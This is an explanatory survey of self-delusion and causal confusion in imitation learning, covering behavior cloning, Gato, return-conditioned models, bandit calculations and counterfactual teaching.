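# Self-delusion and causal confusion in sequence models trained to imitate agents

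## Imitating an agent from recordings, and two ways it fails

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a task from recordings of someone else doing it. In the simplest method, behavior cloning, a model learns to predict what the recorded performer did next, then does what it predicts. Such a model can predict well and still act badly, and self-delusion and causal confusion are two ways this happens. In self-delusion, the model treats its own past actions as if the performer, who knew more, had chosen them. In causal confusion, it relies on something that was correlated with the performer's actions but didn't cause them. Either can occur in any system built this way, such as a simulated car or a chatbot.

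### Prediction turned into action

The performer, whether a person or a program, is usually called the expert. A recording pairs what could be observed at each moment with what the expert did. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation or history. Behavior cloning fits a policy to the recorded pairs in the way one would train a program to label photographs, with the situation as the photograph and the expert's action as the label. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, training tries to minimize the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, which means raising the probability of the expert's actions. The sum doesn't measure outcomes, such as whether a car arrived safely. The trained policy is called a clone.

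*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Large-scale robot control today relies mainly on behavior cloning and its relatives, according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released about 3,500 hours of recordings in which people steer two-armed robots through 195 tasks, along with clones that can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets. They also tested whether quick measurements on recordings predict how well a robot will perform. The validation loss, which is the training loss computed on recordings held back from training, did not significantly track real performance. The distance between predicted and recorded movements did better, but it could not show how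 a policy would fail.

Many clones are sequence models, which predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next piece of a text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how to run one as an agent. DeepMind's model, Gato, has about 1.2 billion parameters. The team turned images, joint angles, button presses and text into one stream of numbered tokens, and trained Gato to predict the text and the logged actions of the agents that had produced the data. To play a game, Gato first receives part of a demonstration and then the opening screen. It assigns a probability to every possible next action token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. This repeats until an action is complete. The software then sends the action to the game, adds the action and the new screen to the stream, and starts again.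 Gato predicts from at most the latest 1,024 tokens. On over 450 of 604 tasks, it got more than half of the way from random play to the expert's score.

In training, every past action in the stream came from the expert, but in use, the actions after the demonstration are Gato's own samples, and nothing in the input marks the change. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) concluded that one can't in general expect a sequence model run this way to behave like the expert without extra assumptions about what the model can observe.

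### What an imitator cannot see

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training a self-driving car on recordings of human drivers in winter. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down even where no ice shows on the road. The recordings contain the slow driving but not the forecast. Ice is then a hidden variable, something that influenced the expert or the world but is absent from the imitator's input.

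A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes one look informative about the other. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a robot crossing a maze while wind disturbs both its compass and its movements. In the recordings, the needle points east when the robot turns right, because the same eastward gust causes both. An imitator that learns to follow the needle steers into walls once the wind changes. The ice is also a confounder, because it affects both the drivers' speed and the tires' grip.

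What you can infer from an action depends on who chose it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer something about the season, because people water their lawns in dry months, but someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season. Both can infer that the pavement will get slippery. Conditioning on the running sprinkler means treating it as evidence, including evidence about what caused it. An intervention, written do(a) for an action a, treats the sprinkler as set from outside, so you can still infer its consequences but not its usual causes.

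Recordings also limit which situations a learner encounters. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report on training language models from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with chess. Off-policy training, which uses only the expert's recordings, is like watching a grandmaster make superb moves in positions a novice will seldom reach. On-policy training, which uses situations the learner itself produced, is like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves. The most widely used on-policy method for imitation is DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for situations the learner's policy has reached.

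A model trained only on recordings is exposed to distribution shift, the difference between the situations in its training data and those it meets in use. For example, recordings of a good driver almost never show the car halfway onto the verge. If a model trained on them drifts there, it has little training data to guide its steering, and its next mistake may take it further off the road.

### The menu

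Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation at a fast-food counter. A customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it is tacos, and the assistant agrees. When asked again, the assistant still answers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it a second time and it agrees, but it answers cheeseburgers again at the next question.

In the transcripts such an assistant might have learned from, an employee who says that cheeseburgers are on the menu has generally read the menu. The statement is good evidence about what the kitchen serves, and using it helps a model predict the rest of the transcript. But the assistant hasn't read a menu, and its first answer was sampled from the plausible ones. Once that answer is in the conversation, the model conditions on it as though an informed employee had said it. It therefore treats its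 own guess as evidence that the guess is right, and weighs the customer's correction against that evidence. Self-delusion is this error of conditioning on one's own actions as if the expert, with the expert's knowledge, had chosen them.

The dialogue is invented, and other faults could produce the same words, such as a strong initial leaning towards cheeseburgers or a failure to keep track of corrections. The icy road is a clearer example. As Vuorio and colleagues describe it, a clone that infers the road conditions from the drive so far could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. Unlike the human drivers' speed, the clone's speed carries no information about ice, because the clone never had the forecast.

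Hiding the past from the clone would leave it unable to tell an icy day from a dry one, so it would mix the behavior suited to each. It needs the history to find out, for instance from how the car slid at the last bend. The slide is legitimate evidence about the ice, but the clone's own choice of speed is not. The conditional policy infers the hidden variable from both past actions and past observations, and ordinary behavior cloning on full histories approaches this policy when it succeeds. The interventional policy infers the hidden variable only from the results of its past actions.

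### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues give an example, involving no secret knowledge, in which two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, the network without the dashboard drives well. The network with the dashboard brakes only when the light is on, but the light stays off until something applies the brake.

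Training does not weed out this useless rule because it predicts the recorded actions almost perfectly. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes for three seconds. "Brake when the light is on" gives the wrong prediction for the first of those thirty pictures, before the light has come on, and for one more just after the driver lets go. It is right for the other twenty-nine, and for all the cruising before and after. A light in a fixed place is also much easier to pick out of an image than the pedestrian the driver braked for. The rule therefore adds little to the training error, but it fails at the moment that matters, when the driver must start braking. This reliance on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them is called causal confusion. Its telltale sign is that a clone gets worse when it receives more information. The car is a thought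 experiment, but the same paper also demonstrates the effect in games and simulated control tasks.

In practice, the policy's own previous action often plays the same role as the lamp. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A clone that relies on it will keep braking after a single mistaken touch of the brake. The opposite error is more alarming. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the car keeps rolling towards a pedestrian and brakes late or never. In copycat behavior, a policy repeats its recent actions instead of responding to the present situation. Removing past actions from the input may not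 prevent this, because the policy can recover them from a few successive camera frames, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out. Park and Levine still consider it one of the field's puzzles that access to history can hurt a clone.

### Two failures and many names

Either failure can cause repetition, so the two are easy to confuse. In self-delusion, the expert knew something that the model cannot observe, whereas in causal confusion the model may be able to observe the relevant cause, like the pedestrian through the windshield, but uses another input. Vuorio and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that the earlier work on causal confusion assumed that the imitator observes the full state, but their problem has a hidden variable that the imitator must infer. De Haan co-wrote both papers, which lends the distinction some authority.

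The two failures need different remedies. Blacking out the dashboard fixes the car's problem, but hiding part of the assistant's input wouldn't tell it what is on the menu. More data could also help the car, because with enough recordings of the moment drivers begin to brake, a model that relied on the lamp would have noticeably higher training error. But Ortega and colleagues argue that when a variable is hidden from the model, the bias remains no matter how capable the model is or how large the dataset.

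Spencer and colleagues deny that causal confusion is a problem about causes. In the tasks that de Haan's team studied, the past states and actions are all recorded, so there is no confounder in the strict sense, and cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the remaining failure to distribution shift, made worse because the clone's actions feed back into its inputs. This seems correct for the brake light example. But no one has unlimited data, and the clone trained on the data available does rely on the lamp and ignore the pedestrian. Spencer's team also accepts that an unobserved confounder would do damage even with infinite data, so the distinction between the two failures stays roughly the same.

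*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats the two failures together. It attributes self-delusion to latent variables and causal confusion to non-causal features of observed states, then shows how to model both as hidden confounding. Its running example is airline pricing, where the people who set fares know about seasonal patterns and upcoming events that are missing from the dataset.

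Both failures have several names. Self-delusion is also called auto-suggestive delusion, in the paper with the cheeseburger example, and causal delusion, by Vuorio's and Shao's teams. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) equates it with the "latching effect", a term it also applies to cars that keep steering or braking as before. Causal confusion is called causal misidentification in de Haan's paper, and elsewhere the inertia problem or the copycat problem. The last name goes back to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which presented copying the previous action as one prominent class of causal confusion. Later papers often drop that qualification, and *BPP* (2026), on robots with long memories, uses "copycat problem" and "causal confusion" interchangeably. It is clearer to use "copycat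 behavior" and "latching" only for the repetition itself, whichever failure produced it.

Both failures raise the question of whether a clone, even one that does well, acts to bring something about or repeats what went together in the recordings. One can view any policy as what *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls an "action model", a predictor of actions from the history and the task. A human driver brakes to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and would swerve if the brakes failed. A clone of that driver had only the record of which actions went with which sights, but on most roads it makes the same movements. The car with the brake light looks like a clear case of a policy tracking a correlation. The assistant is harder to interpret, because a mistaken inference does not by itself rule out an aim. A person who is wrong about the menu may still be trying to tell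 customers the truth.

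## Why a model takes its own actions as evidence

One can calculate the fast-food assistant's mistake exactly in problems small enough to work by hand. Ortega and Braun were the first to point out the mistake, in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), and treated it at greater length in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010). In both papers they imagine a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate one more data point. She would not add the simulated point to her data, because it only reflects what the model already contained. But suppose the source of the data receives her simulated point and produces its next value in response. That value is real data, and she can't interpret it without knowing which point she supplied. So she has to keep the simulated point in her calculation as a given, without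 treating the fact that it came up as evidence.

A model trained to imitate an informed expert learns to treat the expert's actions as evidence of what the expert knew. When the model acts on its own, it treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though it generated them without the expert's knowledge.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues later reduced the problem to three variables. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The number of the prize box, θ, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box. The recordings include the number of the opened box, a, and the outcome, o, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog, but they don't include θ. Half of them show a prize in box 1, and half show a prize in box 2.

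A model trained on these recordings predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, only θ = 1 fits that choice, so

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and P(o = +1 | a = 1) = 1.

The prize duly appears every time.

Now the same model has to choose. It samples a box from its own prediction, which gives each box probability 1/2, and gets box 1. Its probabilities are the same as before, so it again assigns probability 1 to θ = 1 and predicts the prize. If it had sampled box 2, it would have predicted the prize there with the same certainty, but whichever box it samples, it will find a frog half the time.

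Treating the choice as an intervention removes the error. Nothing that depends on θ influenced the choice, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and the chance of the prize is an average over both possible positions:

P(o = +1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This answer depends on how the prize gets into a box, which can't be determined from the recordings alone. Suppose instead that a host puts the prize into whichever box the player picks. The recordings would look the same, but choosing box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so it would be correct to be certain that box 1 holds the prize.

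If the game ends after one box, the false certainty does no harm, since a model without access to θ can only guess anyway. It becomes harmful when a later decision depends on it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who has private knowledge of whether a stock will rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trader's record buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. If such predictions also set the size of the stake, the model would bet heavily on trades that are as likely to lose as to win.

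After opening a box, the model can update on what it found as well as on what it did. There are two ways to do so, and in each case one divides by the sum over all values of θ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning differs from intervening only in that it includes the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. The action still appears in both formulas, inside P(o | θ, a), because one can't learn anything from seeing a frog without knowing which box it came out of.

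Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Intervening gives the correct answer, θ = 2, with certainty. Conditioning gives no answer, because the right-hand side is zero for both values of θ: an expert would not have opened box 1 if θ were 2, and box 1 would not have held a frog if θ were 1. No recording contains this case, so what a trained network does next depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

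### Five arms

When the expert is less consistent, the clone avoids this dead end and the error builds up over time. In the second example from Ortega and colleagues, the expert plays a slot machine with five arms (a multi-armed bandit). Each arm is equally likely to be the best one, θ. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and every other arm with probability 0.25. The expert knows θ but pulls the best arm only with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The clone sees the pulls and the rewards but not θ.

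Suppose the clone's first pull fails. If the clone conditions on its own pull, the pull counts as evidence that the arm is the best, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best (0.6 against 0.1). The failure counts as evidence against this, because the best arm fails a third as often as the others (0.25 against 0.75). Together, the pull and the failure double the odds of the pulled arm over any other arm (6 × 1/3 = 2). The correct update ignores the pull and multiplies the odds by 1/3. The following table shows both updates for a first pull, where the clone starts with a 0.2 chance of pulling any given arm.

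| Result of first pull | Update | Odds of that arm over any other | Probability that it is the best | Chance of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | Conditioning | 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| No reward | Intervening | 1 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Reward | Conditioning | 18 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Reward | Intervening | 3 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

So a conditioning clone becomes more likely to repeat its first pull whether or not the pull paid.

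Ortega and colleagues give the numbers needed to work out whether later failures would correct this, but not the calculation that follows. Suppose a clone is already almost certain that arm w is the best, when the best arm is really t. Its log-odds of w against t, ln[P(w)/P(t)], rise as it becomes more wrong. Because it is almost certain of w, the clone acts as the expert would if w were the best, pulling w with probability 0.6 and t with probability 0.1. The remaining pulls go to the other three arms and do not affect the comparison between w and t.

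Each pull of w adds ln 6 to the log-odds and each pull of t subtracts ln 6. The actions therefore contribute an average of 0.6 ln 6 − 0.1 ln 6 = 0.5 ln 6, or about +0.90, per round.

The rewards also change the log-odds. Arm w pays a quarter of the time. Each payment adds ln 3 and each failure subtracts ln 3, so a pull of w lowers the log-odds by 0.5 ln 3 on average. A pull of t, which pays three quarters of the time, has the same average effect. The clone pulls one of these two arms with probability 0.7, so rewards contribute an average of −0.35 ln 3, or about −0.38, per round.

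Under conditioning, the log-odds in favor of the wrong arm change by 0.5 ln 6 − 0.35 ln 3, or about +0.51 per round, so the odds grow by a factor of roughly 1.7 each round. The rewards favor the correct arm throughout, but the clone also treats its own pulls as evidence, and they outweigh the rewards. Under intervention only the rewards count, so the log-odds change by about −0.38 per round and the odds shrink by about a third. More experience therefore makes the conditioning clone worse, and training it on more recordings would only make its estimate of the factor of 6 more accurate.

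The interventional policy recovers from any starting point. It pulls each arm with probability at least 0.1, so it pulls w or t at least a fifth of the time, and each such pull moves the log-odds by about −0.55 on average. The conditioning clone settles on an arm largely through early luck. Sometimes this is the best arm, and then the clone's own pulls and the rewards reinforce each other.

Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of twenty pulls for each policy, with arm 1 as the best. In one conditioning run, the model pulls arm 3 nineteen times and collects five rewards. In another, it settles on arm 1 from the sixth pull onward. In the third, it pulls arm 2 fourteen times, and when it tries arm 1 once and gets a reward, it immediately returns to arm 2. The interventional runs each try four or five arms before settling, and arm 1 accounts for 25 of the 30 pulls in the second halves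 of those runs.

These runs go in the direction the calculation predicts, but they are steadier than the stated numbers would normally produce. Neither policy should pull an arm with probability above 0.6, because even the expert doesn't. Eighteen pulls of arm 3 in a row, as in the first run, would then have a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. The team may have picked striking runs or generated them with a less erratic policy. Either way, the runs are illustrations, and Swamy and colleagues, among others, later made the measurements on trained networks.

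### Drawing a guess and acting on it

The interventional policy is Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for playing a bandit without knowing which arm is best. The player draws one guess about the arms at random, in proportion to how probable each guess currently is, and pulls the arm that would be best if the guess were right. The player then uses the result to update the probabilities and draws again.

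The interventional policy chooses its next action from the average

Σ P(next action | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations),

where the sum runs over all values of θ. To sample from an average like this, one can first draw a value of θ according to its weight and then draw the action that the expert would take for that θ. That is Thompson sampling, except that it copies whatever the expert does, errors included, where the classic version takes the best action. In *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, a tutorial on his website, Ortega derives the classic version for a bandit with unknown payoff rates. Once he treats past pulls as interventions, all the posterior needs is two counts for each arm, of the pulls that paid and the pulls that didn't. How often the player chose an arm matters only through these results. In his simulations this came very close to the best possible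 strategy.

An agent avoids the delusion by updating its probabilities only after observations, not by choosing at random. The conditioning clone also draws a guess and acts on it, but it updates its probabilities after its own actions too, so it draws from the wrong ones. In Ortega and Braun's formulation, this is the only difference between a naive mixture of experts and what they call the Bayesian control rule. They proved that the rule converges to the right expert's behavior if, roughly, evidence accumulates in a similar way from one run to the next and hypotheses that the agent can't tell apart recommend the same actions.

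An agent can avoid drawing false conclusions from its own actions and still behave suboptimally. Ortega and Braun give an example in which a reward comes only after k presses in a row of the right one of two buttons. A planner that set out to learn which button is right would press one of them k times. The Bayesian control rule draws a new guess at every step, so it switches between the buttons at random and needs around 2^k presses before it hits the right one k times in a row. Vuorio and colleagues likewise say that the interventional policy, which doesn't choose actions for what they would reveal, may not identify the hidden variable as fast as possible.

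A network can learn this policy through ordinary prediction if the actions in its input come from someone uninformed. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer on five-armed bandits. Each training example paired a record of arms pulled at random rates with the best arm as the answer to predict. When the model acted on new bandits, with its own pulls added to the record, it explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose. The team also proved that, under some conditions, the model is equivalent to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes such a model as in effect forming a posterior over possible tasks from the record, sampling one task, and acting optimally for it.

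There is no delusion because the term P(a | θ) cancels out. Someone who pulls arms without knowing θ is equally likely to make a given pull whatever θ is, so the term is the same for every θ. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) adds that the algorithm that generated the record doesn't have to perform well. By the same reasoning, it must not know too much about θ, or its choices would again carry information about θ that the model's own choices lack. Prediction causes no delusion here because the expert supplies only the answers, whereas in behavior cloning it also supplies the history. If the expert is available during training, Ortega and colleagues' method of counterfactual teaching separates the answers from the history again.

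### Asking for success

A popular way to get good behavior from a mixed set of recordings is to label each one with its return, the total reward it achieved, and train a model to predict actions given that label. The user then supplies a high label when running the model. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, works this way.

Ortega and colleagues object that choosing the return label is itself an action. In the recordings, a high return is evidence about the world, such as that the task was easy or the agent was lucky. When the model is used, the operator chooses the number, so it is no longer evidence of anything, but the model still conditions on it as if it were.

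Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give a gambling example in *You Can't Count on Luck*. The recordings contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Among the recordings with a return of 1, two thirds took the sure payment and one third took the gamble and won. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17, when it could have had a certain 1. More data doesn't fix this, because the model imitates the recordings with a return of 1, and the gamble always wins in those.

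The misleading variable in this example is the outcome of the gamble, which no one knew in advance. But the error has the same structure as with the boxes, since the model draws a conclusion about the world from something the world did not help determine. Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the world's responses to actions unchanged. The average return of a way of playing meets this condition, unlike a return that depends on luck, and they built their alternative method on such averages.

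*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a reassuring result about the closely related practice of keeping only the successful recordings and imitating those. When done exactly, this never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that made the recordings. When it fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. For example, if a policy chooses equally often between two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the method raises its success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

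Russo's guarantee is compatible with the gambling example. If success means a return of exactly 1, asking for it raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6, but this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded policy chose its actions using only the recorded state or history, and prize-or-frog violates that assumption. The expert there always succeeds, so there are no failures to discard, yet the clone succeeds only half the time.

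Sometimes a model is misled because its training data came from players who act differently than it would. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart, and a model trained on these games and conditioned on winning does so two thirds of the time. But after an opening diamond, this model would always choose two more, since no other continuation wins. It chooses its first card as though a random player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and they proved that repeatedly retraining a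 model on its own play reduces it. In the card game, one round of retraining raises the share of opening diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, and the next raises it to 2/3.

### Why reinforcement learning usually escapes

Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect more reward, also have to infer hidden facts from their own experience. They have done so for decades without raising concerns about self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues explain that this is because a standard reinforcement learning model describes only the world. It treats an action as a setting, like the position of a dial, that determines the probabilities of the next observation. Because the action is not a random variable with causes of its own, there is no P(a | θ) to include by mistake, and what practitioners call conditioning on the action already gives the interventional posterior.

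Ortega and Braun make the same point about decision theory. An agent that calculates the best policy and then follows it gives that policy probability 1, so it learns nothing from seeing itself follow the policy. Self-delusion arises when a designer instead trains one model to predict both actions and observations as items in a single stream, which is also what makes sequence models convenient for imitation. Ortega and colleagues also see a parallel in the brain. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations that the movement causes. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

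### When the effect is small

Self-delusion can occur only if the expert was guided by a variable θ that is hidden from the model. If the model can see everything that guided the expert, its own action adds nothing to what it already knows about θ, so conditioning on the action and treating it as an intervention give the same predictions. Very informative observations have nearly the same effect. If the first image from a game shows plainly which game it is, the model has no uncertainty about the game for its actions to distort. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical domains are like this.

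The effect also shrinks when the expert is erratic. If the expert pulled all five arms equally often, its choices would carry no information about θ and P(a | θ) would cancel, but there would also be nothing worth imitating. Cleaner demonstrations can make the clone worse. If the expert always pulls the best arm, the conditioning clone assigns probability 1 to its first pull being the best arm, and no number of failures can change that. It repeats this first random choice forever. The choice has a one-in-five chance of being the best arm, so the clone earns an average of 0.35 per pull, the same as pulling arms at random, while the expert earns 0.75.

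Vuorio and colleagues state the general rule that the conditional and interventional policies behave alike when most of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the world's responses, but the delusion is large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. They varied the bandit's expert from always right to pulling at random, and its rewards from reliable to uninformative. The interventional policy did about as well as the expert throughout, while the conditional policy matched the expert only where the expert was noisier than the rewards.

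By the log-odds calculation, a false conviction in this bandit sustains itself when a pull is stronger evidence about which arm is best than a reward is. With the original numbers, the likelihood ratio is 6 for pulls (0.6 against 0.1) and 3 for rewards (0.75 against 0.25), so the conviction grows. The two would balance if the expert pulled the best arm only 3/7 of the time (about 43%) and each of the others 1/7 of the time, or if, with the original expert, the best arm paid 6/7 of the time (about 86%) and the others 1/7. If the expert favored the best arm less than this, or the arms' payout rates differed more, a wrong conviction would fade on average, although the clone's own pulls would still slow the correction.

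Vuorio and colleagues mention a further case that averages can hide, in which the hidden variable affects the expert everywhere but affects the world only in some places. The icy road is probably an example, because the forecast affects the drivers' speed along the whole route, but a car's tires may reveal ice only when it brakes or turns. On a long straight, a clone that happens to start fast gets no real information about the surface to counter the false evidence of its own speed. It may not get any until it is already in the bend.

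## What can be proved about learning from recordings alone

Someone who knew exactly how θ affects the expert and the world could compute the interventional policy from its formula. A network has only examples, from which it learns how often each action follows each history, so its policy depends on who produced the histories and who supplied the target actions.

### An expert on call

Ortega and colleagues give a training procedure, called counterfactual teaching, that leads to the interventional policy. The trainer draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the learner. The learner then assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, samples an action from this prediction, carries it out, and stores it in memory. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point, given θ and everything that has happened so far. The learner's loss is −log of the probability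 it gave to the expert's action. The trainer discards the expert's answer, so that it affects neither the task nor the learner's memory. The task then responds to the learner's action, and the next round begins.

Suppose a player in prize-or-frog may choose a second time. The expert knows where the prize is, so the expert's recordings never show a player opening box 1 and finding the frog. In counterfactual teaching, the learner often does this during training, and the expert then gives the right answer, "box 2".

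In the five-armed bandit, some histories consist of a single pull of arm 3 without a reward. After such a history in the expert's recordings, the expert pulls arm 3 again 27% of the time, as a conditioning clone would. In counterfactual teaching, where the learner made the first pull blindly, the expert names arm 3 only 14% of the time, as the interventional policy would. The two cases have the same visible history and loss function and differ only in who made the first pull.

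The general proof uses the probability of a whole training episode, which is

P(θ) × ∏ [P(a | history) × P(ā | θ, history) × P(o | θ, a, history)],

where a is the learner's action, ā is the expert's answer and o is the observation. The learner's own factor, P(a | history), doesn't contain θ, so it cancels when one works out how probable each value of θ is after a given history. This leaves the posterior under intervention. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so training pushes the learner towards the interventional policy, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent it.

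The expert has to be available while the learner acts, because the histories don't exist beforehand and the right answer depends on the θ of that episode. The method also becomes unwieldy when roles aren't fixed. Ortega and colleagues note that in a conversation, where either party may write the next word, a model would have to learn each word in two versions, one observed and one self-produced. A sequence of three binary symbols has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol can be either version.

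DAgger also asks an expert what to do in situations that the learner has reached, but it was designed to counter distribution shift, and its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. In the bandit, a large set of recordings covers every short sequence of pulls and rewards, so the clone meets no unfamiliar situations. Even a clone that predicts the expert perfectly on these recordings needs the queries, because the right answer to the same history changes from 27% to 14% when the clone takes over. Swamy and colleagues call the problem covariate shift, which usually means that the inputs change in frequency while the right answer to each stays the same. The term fits here only if the hidden variable counts as an input.

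In practice, the distinction matters less. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an interactive imitation algorithm from 2010, when FORWARD uses the same loss. Engineers who used such methods to keep a vehicle on the road may also have been removing self-delusion without intending to.

### Where the recording stops

Ortega and colleagues consider trying counterfactual teaching when the expert is gone and only recordings remain. The trainer picks a recording in which the expert opened box 1 and found the prize. The learner predicts the expert's action, and the trainer scores the prediction against "box 1". Then the learner samples its own action, box 2. The trainer can't continue the episode, because the recording doesn't show what box 2 held.

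The trainer could switch to one of the many recordings that begin with box 2, but in all of them θ is 2 and the box holds the prize. A learner trained on such spliced episodes would find a prize in whichever box it opened, which is the delusion that the training was meant to prevent. The same switch causes a subtler error in the bandit, where arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the recordings that begin with it, but in only 20% of the episodes in which a learner picks it blindly.

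More data doesn't help, because even a dataset that contains every possible sequence contains them in the proportions that an informed expert produced. Adding data only makes the estimate of 60% more precise. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and concluded that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

This argument applies to recordings of an informed expert acting, not to every fixed dataset. Lee and colleagues' Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which plays bandits, avoids the delusion because a player who didn't know θ supplied its training histories, and the expert supplied only the answers that the model learned to predict.

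The model's training is in effect counterfactual teaching with a substitute acting in the learner's place, so the trainer can collect all the answers beforehand. Lee and colleagues proved that the model can even learn faster than the algorithms that gathered its histories. But the substitute may reach different situations than the model later does, and then ordinary distribution shift returns.

### Matching the expert in the long run

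A learner without the expert's knowledge is bound to make some early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask whether it can match the expert on average over a long episode. They measure the gap

(1/T) × (expert's expected total reward − learner's expected total reward)

and let the number of steps, T, grow without limit.

The theorem concerns a hidden variable, the context, that stays constant throughout an episode. It assumes that the history eventually reveals everything about the context that matters for reward, and that at least one available policy eventually matches the expert. It also assumes that the expert can recover from any single mistake while losing at most a fixed amount of reward, H.

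For methods that query the expert on the learner's own histories, the long-run gap is at most H times the error that remains late in the episode, so the gap vanishes if that error does. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound, without the factor H, for on-policy methods that don't need to query the expert. These methods run the learner in the environment and adjust its behavior until the statistics match those of the recordings.

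For off-policy methods such as behavior cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at all steps. An error of 1/(t + 1) at step t shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that cloning fails, so Swamy and colleagues give an example in which it does. A learner walks along a cliff, steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and earns nothing after a fall. Its chance of still standing after T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1), which is 1/(T + 1), so in the long run it loses almost all the reward. The example has no hidden context, so it demonstrates ordinary compounding of errors. Because nobody can recover from a fall, the problem also doesn't meet the conditions under which on-policy methods are safe.

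The five-armed bandit is better evidence that off-policy training can fail even where on-policy training provably succeeds. Its context stays fixed, the best arm can eventually be identified from the rewards, and a bad pull lowers the reward only for that pull. Yet once a conditioning clone is nearly certain of a wrong arm, its log-odds for that arm rise on average, and a random walk with an upward drift has a positive chance of never coming back down. In episodes where this happens, the clone earns 0.30 per pull indefinitely, while the expert earns 0.55.

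### Endless recordings

Swamy and colleagues conclude that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. Vuorio and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. Infinitely many recordings of infinite length are enough to determine the interventional policy exactly, without access to the expert or the environment. They assume that the hidden variable stays fixed within each recording, and that each recording contains every combination of state and action infinitely often, a condition called recurrence.

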